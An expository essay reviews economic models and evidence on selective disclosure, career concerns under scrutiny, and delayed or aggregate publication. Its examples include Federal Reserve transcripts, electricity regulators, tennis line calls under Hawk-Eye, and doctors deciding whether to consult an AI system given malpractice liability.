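Before seeing a reading, a sender expects less perceived disagreement from a receiver with a similar opinion. If senders choose their audiences, as people partly do on social media, they pick the listeners who will learn least from them. They also prefer a receiver who is somewhat less confident than they are, since such a person is easier to persuade, but not one so open-minded that every extreme reading changes the receiver's opinion sharply. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a sender whose prior has a standard deviation of 0.8 does best with a receiver whose prior has a standard deviation of about 1.27.

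Hoffmann, Khalmetski and Le Quement (2018), in an earlier draft under the same title, show how this could slow the correction of a mistake. In their simpler model, the truth is either 0 or 1, and a reading is right with probability p. Suppose p is 0.7, the truth is 1, and a receiver meets informed senders whose priors are spread evenly between certainty of 0 and certainty of 1. A receiver who starts undecided sees a correct reading in 49% of these meetings, but one who starts 90% sure of the wrong answer sees one in only 14%. The difference arises because senders keep evidence back, whereas in most accounts of confirmation bias the receiver avoids it.

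### Why each side expects the other to come round

Two people with different priors can each expect evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. In the dosing example, the doctor expects a reading to move the court from 2 to 0.8 on average, and the court expects it to move the doctor from 0 to 0.4. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, the later version of that work, prove that if the priors and the evidence are suitably ordered, both people also expect the gap between their views to shrink, though a particular result may widen it.

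In the rare disease example, one positive test greatly widened the gap between the doctor's and the court's beliefs. But the doctor thinks only about one test in a hundred will be positive, and a negative result closes the gap almost completely. The doctor therefore expects the gap to fall from 0.9 percentage points to an average of 0.46 after the test, while the court expects an average of 0.82.

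The theorem requires one person's prior to give steadily more weight, relative to the other's, to higher values of the unknown quantity. Any two priors about a yes-or-no question satisfy this. Normal priors with different variances don't, because the less confident person gives more weight to both extremes. In the dosing example, which fails the condition, the doctor would expect the average gap to fall from 2 to 1.72 if the court saw every reading, but the court would expect it to rise to 2.61. The court would expect this wider gap even though it also expects the evidence to bring the doctor's estimate closer to the court's prior mean.

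### Hiding disagreement can create more of it

That difference in expectations determines whether the doctor would want a rule requiring the doctor to show every reading. If the doctor is equally likely to have a reading or not, the doctor would expect a gap under the rule of 1.72 with a reading and 2 without one, for an average of 1.86. When the doctor instead shows only the convenient readings, the average perceived gap is 2.12. Hiding awkward readings lowers the average by about 0.10, but the court's suspicion when the doctor has nothing to show raises it by about 0.36.

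The court's suspicion hurts the doctor more than the doctor thinks it should, because the doctor expects to hide about 21% of readings, while the court, which considers extreme readings much likelier, expects the doctor to hide 41%. Promising to reveal nothing would be even worse, at 2.30, because the court would then consider the full range of readings possible.

Exchanging the priors reverses the result. When a sender with the prior N(2, 30) faces a receiver with N(0, 5), perceived disagreement is 1.86 if the sender never shows anything and 2.30 if the sender shows everything. Khalmetski and colleagues prove the general rule for a sender who wants to reduce perceived disagreement and can choose full disclosure, no disclosure or deciding case by case. A sender more confident than the receiver commits to full disclosure, such as open records, and a less confident one commits to no disclosure,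 such as a policy of never discussing the subject.

Hoffmann and colleagues found this "hidden cost of political correctness" in the 2018 draft, and Hoffmann, Khalmetski and Le Quement (2019) kept it in the next one. The 2018 measure of perceived disagreement averaged the sender's possible estimates and then compared that average with the receiver's estimate, so a hidden reading that put the sender above the receiver could cancel one that put the sender below. The 2026 measure averages the gaps for each possible reading, so they can't cancel. The result for a confident sender holds under both measures.

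The 2018 draft also analyses how much actual disagreement a third person would expect. If the third person's prior lies between the sender's and the receiver's, that person expects evidence to pull both beliefs towards the middle, and so towards each other. The sender sees the evidence either way, so hiding it only makes the receiver's belief move less, and the third person expects more disagreement than under full disclosure. But if both priors lie on the same side of the third person's, and the sender's is extreme enough, the third person expects hiding evidence to keep the two beliefs closer together. The 2026 paper drops this analysis.

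### When the sender cares about actual disagreement

An analyst who advises an investor has less reason to worry about perceptions if the investor will make the decision. The investor's final estimate is what matters. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser in this position, who wants the best decision but starts with a different opinion from the decision-maker.

Suppose the analyst's prior mean is 2, the investor's is 0, both have a prior variance of 20, and a reading again has noise variance 20. Each moves their estimate halfway toward the reading, so after both see it, the analyst's estimate is always 1 above the investor's. An analyst who feared perceived disagreement would show every reading, because doing so reduces the gap from 2 to 1.

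An analyst who cares about actual disagreement hides moderately bad readings but shows very bad ones. If the analyst has a reading half the time, silence in equilibrium leaves the investor's estimate at about −0.22, and the analyst hides readings between −4.4 and −0.4. A reading of −2 takes the analyst's own estimate to 0. Showing it would move the investor to −1, so silence keeps their estimates closer together. A reading of −10 takes the analyst to −4. Silence would then leave the investor's estimate far too high in the analyst's view, so the analyst shows the reading.

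A sender who fears perceived disagreement therefore hides extreme evidence, while one who fears actual disagreement hides a band of mildly unwelcome evidence. Khalmetski and colleagues find that the preferences over partners also reverse, with the receiver now learning most from a sender who has a similar opinion but a different level of confidence. Senders still prefer like-minded receivers, so letting them choose their audience helps the receiver.

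The proof of this reversal covers only a sender who is no more confident than the receiver, which excludes the doctor in the dosing example. With a more confident sender, there can be several equilibria. In one calculated example, the same sender, facing the same receiver, could hide either the readings between −3.51 and −1.23 or those between −0.41 and −0.04. The receiver gains from a wider difference of opinion in the first equilibrium and loses from it in the second.

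Che and Kartik are mainly interested in how hard the adviser works to get evidence. For the analyst, a reading reduces the expected squared error by 10, whatever the analyst's opinion. The analyst who starts at 2 also expects a reading to cut the average distance between the investor's decision and the right one from 2 to 1, which adds 3 in squared terms. Having a reading to show also spares the analyst the investor's suspicion of silence, which adds at least 0.9 more. An adviser who already agrees with the investor gains only the 10.

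If evidence takes no effort to find, a decision-maker should pick a like-minded adviser, who would hide none of it. If the adviser has to work for it, Che and Kartik prove that one who disagrees at least slightly with the decision-maker is better. Letting the adviser make the decision would remove the extra motives that disagreement gives him to look for evidence. An adviser who shares the decision-maker's opinion but wants her to choose a higher number can hide the same evidence as one who disagrees, but he has less reason to look for it because he doesn't expect it to persuade her.

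### Keeping disagreement from the forecaster

The person running a panel of experts can also decide who hears about a disagreement, and when. *Social Learning from Experts with Uncertain Precision* (Lukyanov, 2025) studied experts who shade their reports towards the prevailing view to protect their reputations. In the newer version, retitled *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, two experts each submit a first forecast that they can't change. One of them may learn whether the other agreed, then both receive new evidence and submit a final forecast. The decision maker sees all the reports at the end.

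A weaker expert sometimes repeats an old forecast when new evidence contradicts it, because her reputation gains more from standing by a forecast that proves right than from correcting one that proves wrong. Learning that a colleague agreed with her makes her more stubborn, while learning that one disagreed would make her revise. But if the organiser announced every disagreement, she could infer agreement whenever the organiser said nothing.

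Lukyanov's solution is for the organiser to reveal some agreements and never reveal a disagreement until the decision date. Silence then hints at disagreement, and the organiser reveals just enough agreements to make the hint strong enough that she follows the new evidence. Let r be the odds in favour of her first forecast, from the feedback alone, at which she becomes willing to drop it. If a colleague's first forecast is right with probability a, the organiser should reveal a share of agreements equal to

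(1 − r) / (a − (1 − a)r)

With a at 0.7 and r at 0.8, that is about 43%. She never learns for certain that anyone disagreed with her. The benefit is small, about three more correct decisions per thousand. Complete secrecy during the revision stage can do better when one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

### What the models leave out

Khalmetski and colleagues assume the receiver knows the sender's prior exactly, but strangers rarely know each other's leanings. In the 2018 draft, if both priors are private and come from the same symmetric distribution, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, since neither party can tell in advance which evidence would divide them. Strangers can't reliably learn each other's leanings by talking, either. When the sender is undecided and the receiver leans one way, the receiver would rather hear evidence for the other side, and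 so has a reason to lie about which way they lean.

Measuring disagreement as the distance between two estimates may also be too simple. *Disagreement judgements capture more than differences in beliefs*, forthcoming in *Cognition*, reports that the sense of disagreement among 238 people tracked that distance but also depended on other things, such as how extreme the beliefs were. Distance alone was not enough to predict whether they would think the other person biased, cold or incompetent. Two people at 50% and 60% might therefore feel that they disagree less than two at 89% and 99%, although the gap is the same. Khalmetski and colleagues call for experiments on how people judge disagreement and on whether senders hide what the theory predicts.

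For anyone under scrutiny, the largest omission in the main 2026 model is that the sender decides only what to disclose. A reading arrives by chance and matters to the sender only for the impression it makes. The sender loses nothing if the receiver acts on less information, and can't reveal a hidden reading by acting on it. A doctor who is still treating the patient also has to choose a dose, and the court may compare that dose with the evidence the doctor showed.

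## How does being watched change the decision itself?

In the dosing example, the doctor feared the court and moved the dose partway towards its estimate, but still used the blood test. People whose careers depend on looking competent may go further and disregard what they know. Whether they do depends on which parts of their work the outside party can see.

### An expert who wants to look able

Prat distinguishes between seeing what someone did and seeing how it turned out, and models an expert whose only aim is a good reputation. Suppose a fund manager must bet on whether a share will rise or fall, when both are equally likely. The fund earns 1 if the bet is right and 0 if it is wrong. Half of all managers are able and half are weak, and neither the investor nor the manager knows which kind this one is.

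Before betting, the manager gets a private signal pointing to a rise or a fall. An able manager always gets the rise signal before a rise, but gets either signal with equal chance before a fall. A weak manager's signal is always a coin toss. Managers therefore get the rise signal before three-quarters of rises and half of falls, and a manager who follows the signal is right 5/8 of the time.

Suppose the investor sees the bet as well as the result, and expects the manager to follow the signal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the manager is able:

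| | Share rose | Share fell |
|---|---|---|
| Manager bet on a rise | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Manager bet on a fall | 0 | 1/2 |

Whatever the share does, a manager who bet on a rise looks at least as good as one who bet on a fall. A manager whose signal points to a fall still thinks the share has a one-in-three chance of rising. Betting on a rise gives an expected reputation of 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or 0.56, while betting on a fall gives 0.33. The manager therefore bets on a rise against the evidence. Once the investor works this out, she learns nothing from the bets, and her manager ignores the signal and is right half the time.

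Now suppose the investor sees only what the fund earned. If she expects the manager to follow the signal, she thinks a successful manager is able with probability 3/5 and an unsuccessful one with probability 1/3. (Prat's paper prints 2/5 for the unsuccessful manager, but the average of the two figures, weighted by the chances of success and failure, must equal the prior of 1/2, which requires 1/3.) The manager's reputation now depends only on whether the bet succeeds. After a fall signal, following it gives an expected reputation of 0.51 and defying it 0.42, so the manager follows it and is right 5/8 of the time.

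Prat calls the signal that is better news about ability the "smart" one. In this example it is the rise signal, which raises the probability that the manager is able from 1/2 to 3/5, while a fall signal lowers it to 1/3. The watched manager copies what an able manager would be expected to do. That need not be the action most likely to be right, since rises and falls are equally common here.

When the investor watches the manager, he makes worse bets and she learns nothing about him. In the older models that Prat reviews, closer observation makes people work less but at least helps an employer tell able workers from weak ones.

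### When the outside party should look

The manager's behaviour depends on how lopsided the skill is. Call the able manager's *edge* the amount by which an able manager is likelier than a weak one to get the correct signal. If rises and falls are equally likely and the rise signal is the smart one, the investor should see the bets only if

edge on falls / edge on rises ≥ P(rise signal | fall) / P(rise signal | rise)

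In the example, the left side of the condition is 0 and the right side is 2/3, so the investor should not look at the manager's bets. If able managers also recognised at least three-quarters of falls, the condition would hold. A manager with a fall signal would then gain more by being right than by pretending to have seen a rise. The bets would be the same whether or not the investor saw them, and she would learn more about the manager by seeing them. If rises and falls are not equally likely, the right side is multiplied by the odds of a rise.

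The investor's promise not to look is hard to keep, because once the manager has bet honestly, the investor would always like to look. Prat points out that she would learn the most by looking in exactly the cases where she should have promised not to. The chief operating officer who learned more from a vague report had the same problem.

Prat also considers an investor who might not see the result. Only fear of being proved wrong deters the manager from faking a rise signal, so the more reliably the investor sees results, the more of the bets she can safely see. The riskiest arrangement is to publish an action long before anyone can judge it. For instance, the provisions of a health reform are visible at once, but its effects take years to appear.

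*Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) shows that letting evaluators see the results of a decision can also do harm when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose an engineer's readings imply a 20% chance that a dam will fail. Evacuating the valley costs 10, and a failure with people still there costs 100, so leaving them there costs 20 on average and evacuation is better. But an engineer who is judged on being right has reason to call the dam safe, because that call would be right 80% of the time.

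Their other result applies when people already hold a strong prior on the question. In that case, if the outside party gains from seeing the consequences as well as the action, it gains more from seeing the consequences alone. It therefore does best by seeing the action alone or the consequences alone.

An official may also care more about looking impartial than looking able. In Fox's *Government transparency and policymaking*, voters worry that a lawmaker is an ideologue, and the lawmaker knows more than they do about which policy is appropriate. Making policy choices easier to identify can then have bad consequences, because a lawmaker who badly wants to keep the job may avoid the better policy if an ideologue would also have chosen it.

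### Why a contract changes the answer

As Prat recounts, Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that when the problem is getting an employee to make an effort, more information about the employee never hurts the employer, and under mild assumptions it strictly helps. In his model, the employer can set in advance how pay will depend on everything she observes.

The employer can always ignore an extra report by leaving it out of the contract, as in Good's theorem. Usually she gains by using it to tell a lazy employee from an unlucky one.

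In Prat's model, the investor and the manager can sign only short contracts at fixed pay, and the manager's reward is what people come to believe about the manager's ability. People can't commit to ignoring what they have seen when they form those beliefs. Seeing the manager's bets would do no harm if the investor could commit years ahead to keeping managers whose bets succeed and dropping the rest, whichever way they bet, and if other employers' opinions didn't matter.

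Prat cites work by Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy showing that people still have strong career motives when their pay depends on results, so the crucial assumption is that there are no long-term contracts. Judges, regulators and central bankers mostly earn a fixed salary, and what they do next depends on other people's opinion of them, so they are closer to Prat's case than to Holmström's.

Scrutiny that distorts an agent's choice can also change how hard the agent works to make a good one. Bar-Isaac (2012), in *Transparency, Career Concerns, and Incentives for Acquiring Expertise*, studies an agent who must work to find out which project is best. If the public sees which project the agent picks, the choice tilts towards particular kinds of project. That can raise or lower the agent's effort, depending on how much knowing the facts contributes to success in those projects.

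### Experts who know how good they are

Prat's manager doesn't know how able he is, and an expert who does know may err in the opposite direction. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) reviews models in which people unsure of their own skill conform, while people sure of it exaggerate because an unexpected choice looks like confidence. In a 2007 model by Gilat Levy, committee members who know their own expertise take contrary positions more often when outsiders can see what they do.

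Levy had applied a similar idea to judges in 2005. In that model, a judge wants to be known for reading the law correctly, and an appeal shows whether the judge did. The chance of an appeal depends on the ruling, so the judge partly chooses how closely others will check it. Levy concludes that such judges contradict earlier decisions too often. This theoretical result is a reason not to assume that scrutiny always makes people timid. Prat did find, though, that conformity weakens but does not disappear when the agent has some knowledge of his own type.

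### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Hansen and colleagues had an unusual chance to see how scrutiny affects a group of experts, the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Its staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that no record from the tapes survived. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that the archives held typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year lag, and members assumed that transcripts of later meetings would be published too.

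The change surprised the committee and was unrelated to the quality of its discussions, so it closely resembles an experiment. Alan Greenspan, then the chair, had warned Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Hansen and colleagues studied the 19 members serving at the time of the change, covering the four years before it and the four years after. They used software that sorts words into themes and measures how much of each speech is about each theme. After the change, members on average spoke longer and cited more numbers. In the discussion of interest rate policy, they made about 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions.

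Those averages could have other causes, such as the business cycle or the light editing of transcripts that began after 1993. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members with each other. A newcomer to the Federal Reserve has more reputation to build than a veteran, so publication should affect newcomers more. The table shows how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years in the system.

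| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | no clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear change | −52% |
| Overlap with the committee's themes | −7% | +5.5% |
| Predicted chance of not dissenting | not measured | +3.5% |

Members prepare for the discussion of the economy over several weeks. In that discussion, the newcomers brought more data and raised a wider range of themes than their colleagues, as one would expect if publication made them prepare more. Economists call this the *discipline effect*. The policy discussion is less rehearsed, and Greenspan opened it by stating his own view. In this part of the meeting, the same newcomers showed conformity. They spoke less often, kept closer to everyone else's themes and used less of the language associated with dissent.

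The evidence for conformity is the weaker of the two. Only one of three measures of overlap shows a clear change in the policy discussion. The dissent figure is predicted from the themes people discussed. In a direct record of voiced dissent, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but too uncertain to support a conclusion. An earlier study by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found less open disagreement with the chair after 1993 but did not separate newcomers from veterans.

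To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much the themes a member raised when discussing the economy reappeared in what others said about policy. After publication, newcomers' themes reappeared more, particularly in Greenspan's remarks. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity. That is a reasonable reading, but the chair repeating a member's themes doesn't prove that the member was right, and the study doesn't test whether interest rate decisions improved.

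### Regulators who avoid complaints

The public eventually saw everything the committee's members said. But often the outside party learns of only one kind of mistake, and the decision-maker can choose to risk the kind that stays hidden.

*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2009) studies the state commissions that regulate American electricity companies. When a company's costs fall, the commission should open a review and cut its prices. The company protests in public if the commission is mistakenly tough, but if the commission is mistakenly generous, the company keeps quiet and few people find out. The title refers to regulators who make whichever decision draws the least protest.

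To see how this affects regulators who know their own ability, suppose that able regulators read a company's costs correctly 90% of the time and weak ones 60%, and that there are equal numbers of each. If they all act on what they read, outsiders will put the chance that a regulator is able at 60% after a tough decision that proves right, 20% after a tough decision that proves wrong, and 50% after a generous decision, from which they learn nothing. A weak regulator who is tough can expect 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20%, or 44%, and so does better by being generous, while an able one can expect 56% and does better by being tough.

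If weak regulators were always generous, outsiders would take toughness as proof of ability, and weak regulators would want to be tough again. In equilibrium, they are therefore generous only part of the time. In this model, decisions are biased when outsiders learn about half of the mistakes, but not when they learn about all or none of them.

The working-paper version of Leaver (2007) uses the length of commissioners' terms to test two theories, with data on 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. In the first, a commissioner with a short term cares more about the next employer's opinion, so the wish to avoid complaints should be stronger and reviews rarer. The rival theory is that companies buy regulators' favour over time, which would make reviews rarer under long terms.

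Longer terms went with more reviews, mostly when costs were falling. A move from a five-year to a six-year term raised the yearly chance of a review by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points for the companies whose costs had fallen most, and there was none for those whose costs had risen most. Five states changed the length of terms during the period, and their average term fell from 6.6 years to 4.8. The share of companies under review fell by 59 points in those states, compared with 33 points in states that kept long terms.

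Each extra year was also associated with household prices 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. Leaver estimates that this saves an average household about $20 a year, but that assumes the household uses about 30,800 kilowatt-hours a year. American homes typically use about a third of that, so the saving is closer to $7.

The result is strong evidence against the theory that regulators are bought, but weaker evidence that they fear complaint. Commissioners with longer terms may know the job better, and most of the review records don't show whether the company or the commission asked for the review. Leaver's best response to the experience explanation is that reviews dropped abruptly after states shortened terms, when commissioners had a nearer end date but had not yet lost any experience.

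### Line calls in tennis

Cameras can show whether a tennis official made a wrong call, whereas in most professions it is hard to tell whether a watched expert decided wrongly. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, used records from Hawk-Eye, a system that reconstructs where the ball landed to within about 3.6 millimetres on average. From 2006, tournaments let players challenge a call and showed Hawk-Eye's verdict on a screen in the stadium. Hawk-Eye had already recorded the ball at some earlier events where players could not challenge, so the researchers could compare officials' mistakes in 109 men's singles matches before the change with those in 589 after it.

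Officials became more willing to call close balls in. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

Officials probably shifted towards wrongly calling balls in, rather than out, because being corrected on that mistake is less unpleasant. If an official wrongly calls a ball in during a rally, the correction usually just gives the other player the point. A wrong "out" call stops play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and a player can dispute that decision too. Officials made this shift even though players got more of the wrong "in" calls corrected, about 34% of those within 100 mm of the line, compared with 22% of the wrong "out" calls.

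Officials' behaviour within matches fits this. After a reversal, their later close calls shifted away from the kind of mistake just shown on the screen, and the shift was larger when the mistake was a wrong "out" call.

Within 100 mm of the line, officials' overall rate of mistakes was 1.1 points lower with machine review, a difference small enough to be chance. On serves within 20 mm of the line, their rate was 7.3 points higher with review, which is consistent with the common worry that people take less care when a machine will catch their errors. The raw figures below are mistakes per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line.

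| | Before review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly called in | 5.61 | 6.19 |
| Wrongly called out | 8.28 | 6.27 |
| Corrected after a challenge | 0 | 3.44 |
| Left standing | 13.89 | 9.02 |

If officials had kept calling as before, the same rate of correction would have left 10.20 mistakes uncorrected. So their reaction helped, if all mistakes matter equally. If a wrong "in" call was more than about four times as harmful as a wrong "out" call, their reaction would have made the system less valuable than a forecast based on their old habits would have suggested. An organisation can easily misjudge a review system by assuming that the people under review will behave as they did before.

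The 2024 version of the study, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, drew bolder conclusions. It reported that umpires had lowered their overall mistake rate and attributed the change to the psychological cost of being overruled by AI. The 2026 version still reports the shift towards "in" calls but no longer treats the overall improvement as established. Almog and colleagues now say they can't tell whether umpires were responding to an algorithm or to review of any kind.

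Even the main finding has two limitations. Review was not randomly assigned to tournaments, and when the researchers kept only the events observed under both systems, the gap between the changes on the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 points to 10.2 and became too uncertain to rule out chance.

### Judging by outcomes

If observing actions causes conformity, the obvious remedy is to observe outcomes instead. Prat cites some loose support from finance. A 1992 study by Josef Lakonishok and others found that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds in shares, even though pension funds are monitored more closely. Company treasurers ask pension fund managers to explain their strategy, while buyers of mutual funds mostly look at the yearly return. The two kinds of fund differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

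Outcomes also have to be visible. Rommeswinkel (2026), in *Preference for Verifiability*, models decision-makers who care about what they will be able to prove. One example is a firm with a fixed budget for cutting carbon emissions, in megatons:

| | Certificates plentiful, power users switch to dirtier supply | Certificates plentiful, no switch | Certificates scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant trees | 70 | 70 | 10 |
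| Buy renewable energy certificates | 60 | 100 | 10 |
| Improve own factories | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Suppose the firm thinks certificates will be scarce one time in ten and the other two cases are equally likely. Renewable certificates then save 73 megatons on average, trees 64 and better factories 40. A firm that wants to prove its savings but can't prove anything about the market will improve its factories, because 40 megatons is the most it can guarantee. If it can show that certificates were plentiful, it will plant trees. It would choose the best option only if it could prove everything. More proof helps at each step here, but Rommeswinkel finds that stricter transparency rules can, in general, lower welfare until verification is complete.

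Another problem arises when the outside party sees only the outcome of the chosen option. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) imagines a government that decides and an opposition that recommends something else. The public wants to know which side is better informed, but it never learns how the opposition's policy would have turned out. It scores each decision together with the recommendation and the result, then picks a winner based on the average score. Each side cares only about being picked.

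If the two sides announce their choices at the same time, some scoring rule will identify the better-informed side in the long run. If one side responds to the other, as oppositions usually do, no scoring rule can do so in general. Even when identification is possible, a scoring rule that achieves it with two options can secure at most half of the benefit that the best decisions would bring, which is no more than a coin toss would secure.

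This is an extreme case, because real governments care about more than winning the comparison. But it shows that a test meant to find the best decision-maker can worsen the decisions it uses as evidence.

### Waiting before publishing

Delayed disclosure preserves the record of a decision but postpones outside judgment of it. Prat reports that all thirty or more countries with open government codes allowed some secrecy while officials were still deciding. Sweden, which has the oldest such law, released working papers and internal recommendations only after the government had carried out the decision. The delegates who drafted the US Constitution also met in secret, and one delegate, George Mason, defended this as a way to avoid misreadings of unfinished work.

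Prat's theory implies that deliberations should stay private until people can see how the decision turned out. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay is long enough to judge an interest rate decision, yet newcomers still changed how they spoke. A delay shorter than a career doesn't remove the career motive. The European Central Bank's planned 30-year delay for its older minutes would outlast most careers, but would presumably also weaken the motive to come prepared.

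### Publishing counts instead of names

An advisory panel on a new drug may include people who have worked for its maker. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) compares three rules for such a panel. Under each rule, every expert files a named report for or against the drug. Once the reports are final, an auditor either publishes nothing about conflicts of interest, publishes each expert's conflict by name, or publishes only how many experts lean each way.

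Outsiders can learn as much about the drug from the number of experts who recommend approval as from their names. Suppose six of ten experts have an interest in approval, the other four have an interest in rejection, and eight recommend approval. At least two must have recommended approval against their own interest. If three did, then one expert with an interest in approval must have recommended rejection. Those two extra reports cancel out, so the names would not change the balance of evidence.

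Experts' incentives depend on whether their interests are published by name, published only as a count, or kept secret. Publishing a name gives that expert an excuse, because people expect a report that matches a known interest and blame the expert less if it proves wrong. Secrecy and a count both remove the excuse. A count also shows how the panel as a whole leans, which makes the rare reports that go against interest easier to notice. In a large panel where almost nobody yet reports against interest, the gain in reputation from doing so is four times as large under secrecy, and five times as large with a count, as when names are published.

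Lukyanov and Salakhov find that, for a certain range of career stakes, only the count can support candid reports within the kind of symmetric behaviour they study. It doesn't guarantee candour, because it is also possible that every expert follows their own interest. The rule also works only if the conflicts are secret beforehand, so it would do little for American doctors paid by drug companies, whose payments are already listed by name in a federal database. Nobody has tried the scheme, and it hides less than its title suggests, because every expert is still accountable for a report under their own name.

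Leaver suggests remedies other than hiding more for the kind of regulators she studied. She would give consumer groups the means to expose decisions that favour companies, and use independent audits that publicise good decisions as well as bad ones. She also favours longer terms and appointing older civil servants more often, since they have less of a career ahead of them to protect.

### Judges who lack the expertise

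The outside parties in these models understand exactly how the expert's information works, but most members of the public don't. C. Thi Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* builds on Onora O'Neill's criticism, in her BBC Reith Lectures, that transparency makes people hide their real reasons and invent others for the public. Nguyen thinks the damage goes deeper than deception, because experts often have reasons that outsiders can't follow. An expert who must justify every choice to outsiders may end up making only choices that outsiders can understand. The same goes for members of a community whose reasons depend on a shared background.

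In the dosing example, this would be a doctor who notices something in the patient's manner that experience has taught her to take seriously. If the court gives no weight to such observations, a dose based on one looks like a clear departure from the standard, and she faces the full penalty. If the penalty is heavy enough, she will stop acting on what she notices, and may also stop noticing it.

Nguyen accepts that transparency also roots out corruption, and offers only a compromise. Critics can point to other benefits of transparency. The newcomers at the Federal Reserve prepared more thoroughly once they knew that outsiders would read their words. Experts who never have to explain themselves to outsiders can hide laziness or prejudice by claiming that outsiders wouldn't understand. The people harmed by a decision may also see things that the experts miss.

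O'Neill would make professionals account for their work to people with the time and experience to assess it. This answers much of Nguyen's worry, since a panel of experienced doctors would know why a patient's manner mattered. It doesn't answer Prat's, because the investor in that model already interprets everything correctly. The manager still ignores the signal because a fall signal, even correctly interpreted, is a bad sign about a manager.

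## When is it safer not to find out?

Prat's fund manager ignored a signal he had already received, but doctors, engineers and companies can often choose whether to get one. Some signals leave a record that a court can use against them. In the dosing example, the doctor did better by never ordering the test, because the court would have read the result differently. Even a record that everybody reads the same way can be dangerous, because it shows that the decision-maker was warned.

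### Consulting an AI system that keeps a record

*Artificial Intelligence on Call* (Dai and Singh, *Journal of Marketing Research*, 2025) models a doctor choosing between a standard treatment plan and a nonstandard one. The nonstandard plan, such as a much higher dose of the same cancer drug, is right for some patients. The doctor judges how likely each plan is to be right, decides whether to consult an AI system, and then prescribes. The system recommends one of the plans, and a court can see the recommendation.

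Dai and Singh compare two rules for deciding who is liable if the patient is harmed. Under the prevailing rule, the standard of care does not change and the system's advice is only evidence. Under an emerging rule, the system's advice becomes the standard of care.

| System's advice | Doctor's choice | Prevailing rule | Emerging rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Follows it | Doctor is safe | Doctor is safe |
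| Standard | Goes against it | Doctor is liable | Doctor is liable |
| Nonstandard | Follows it | Doctor is liable | Doctor is safe |
| Nonstandard | Goes against it | Doctor is safe | Doctor is liable |

The table doesn't show some differences of degree. Under the prevailing rule, a doctor who prescribes the nonstandard plan against the system's advice can expect to lose more than one who never consulted the system, and a doctor who prescribes it with the system's agreement can expect to lose less.

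Suppose, for example, that the right plan is worth 100 more to the patient than the wrong one, and the system is right 80% of the time. Consulting the system leaves the patient 5 worse off, through lost privacy or higher premiums, and earns the doctor a fee of 6. The nonstandard plan earns the doctor an extra 60. If that plan harms the patient, the doctor expects to lose 40 without having consulted the system, 60 after going against the system's advice, and 20 after following it. The doctor gives money and the patient's welfare equal weight.

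A doctor who thinks there is only a 5% chance that the standard plan is right will prescribe the nonstandard plan whatever the system recommends. Consulting the system still brings a fee of 6 and costs the patient 5, for a net gain of 1. But if the nonstandard plan turns out wrong, there is an 80% chance that the record shows a warning, which adds 20 to the expected loss, and a 20% chance that it shows the system agreed, which subtracts 20. The average increase is 12, but the doctor expects the plan to be wrong only 5% of the time, so consulting adds 0.6 to the expected loss overall. This is less than the net gain of 1, so the doctor consults the system and ignores its recommendation.

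At 20%, the same cost is 2.4, which is more than the gain of 1, so the doctor no longer benefits from asking and ignoring the advice. Asking and following it isn't worthwhile either, because the doctor would have to give up the extra 60 whenever the system recommended the standard plan. The doctor therefore doesn't ask. The advice becomes worth having for its own sake only when the uncertainty is even greater.

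| Chance that the standard plan is right | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| Below 8% | Consults the system, prescribes the nonstandard plan regardless |
| 8% to 31% | Doesn't consult it, prescribes the nonstandard plan |
| 31% to 91% | Consults it and follows its advice |
| Above 91% | Consults it, prescribes the standard plan regardless |

The patient gains from a consultation only when that chance is between 25% and 75%, because outside that range the advice is too unlikely to be worth its cost. The doctor therefore consults the system for many patients who don't need it, but not for those with a chance between 25% and 31%, who would benefit.

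In the example, the court's access to the record only partly explains this. If no court could see the advice, the doctor would consult the system for every patient to collect the fee, but would still follow it only when the chance was above 33%, because of the extra 60 for the nonstandard plan. Patients whose chance was between 25% and 31% would then pay for a consultation and get nothing from it. Dai and Singh find that doctors skip useful consultations only when the extra revenue from the nonstandard plan is either very high or very low.

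Liability matters more when revenue is low. If there is no fee for consulting the system and no extra revenue from either plan, the standard plan is safe from lawsuits, while following advice to depart from it carries some risk. The doctor then stops consulting the system at 72%, although patients would benefit up to 75%. At the other end, the doctor starts consulting it at 18%, before patients benefit, because the system's agreement would help in court. Under the emerging rule, following the advice is always safe and the doctor consults the system up to 75%. But Dai and Singh show that this rule increases wasteful consultations for some patients, and that neither rule is better for everyone.

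They also warn that doctors may avoid a system more as it becomes more accurate, because if a doctor ignores a better system and the patient comes to harm, the system's advice is more likely to have been right. If the system in the first example were right 90% of the time, the doctor would stop consulting it and then ignoring its advice at 6% instead of 8%. The warning is therefore correct for some patients, but they lose nothing, because the doctor would have ignored the advice anyway. The doctor would also start following the advice at 17% instead of 31%, so in this example better accuracy makes the doctor consult the system more often where it helps.

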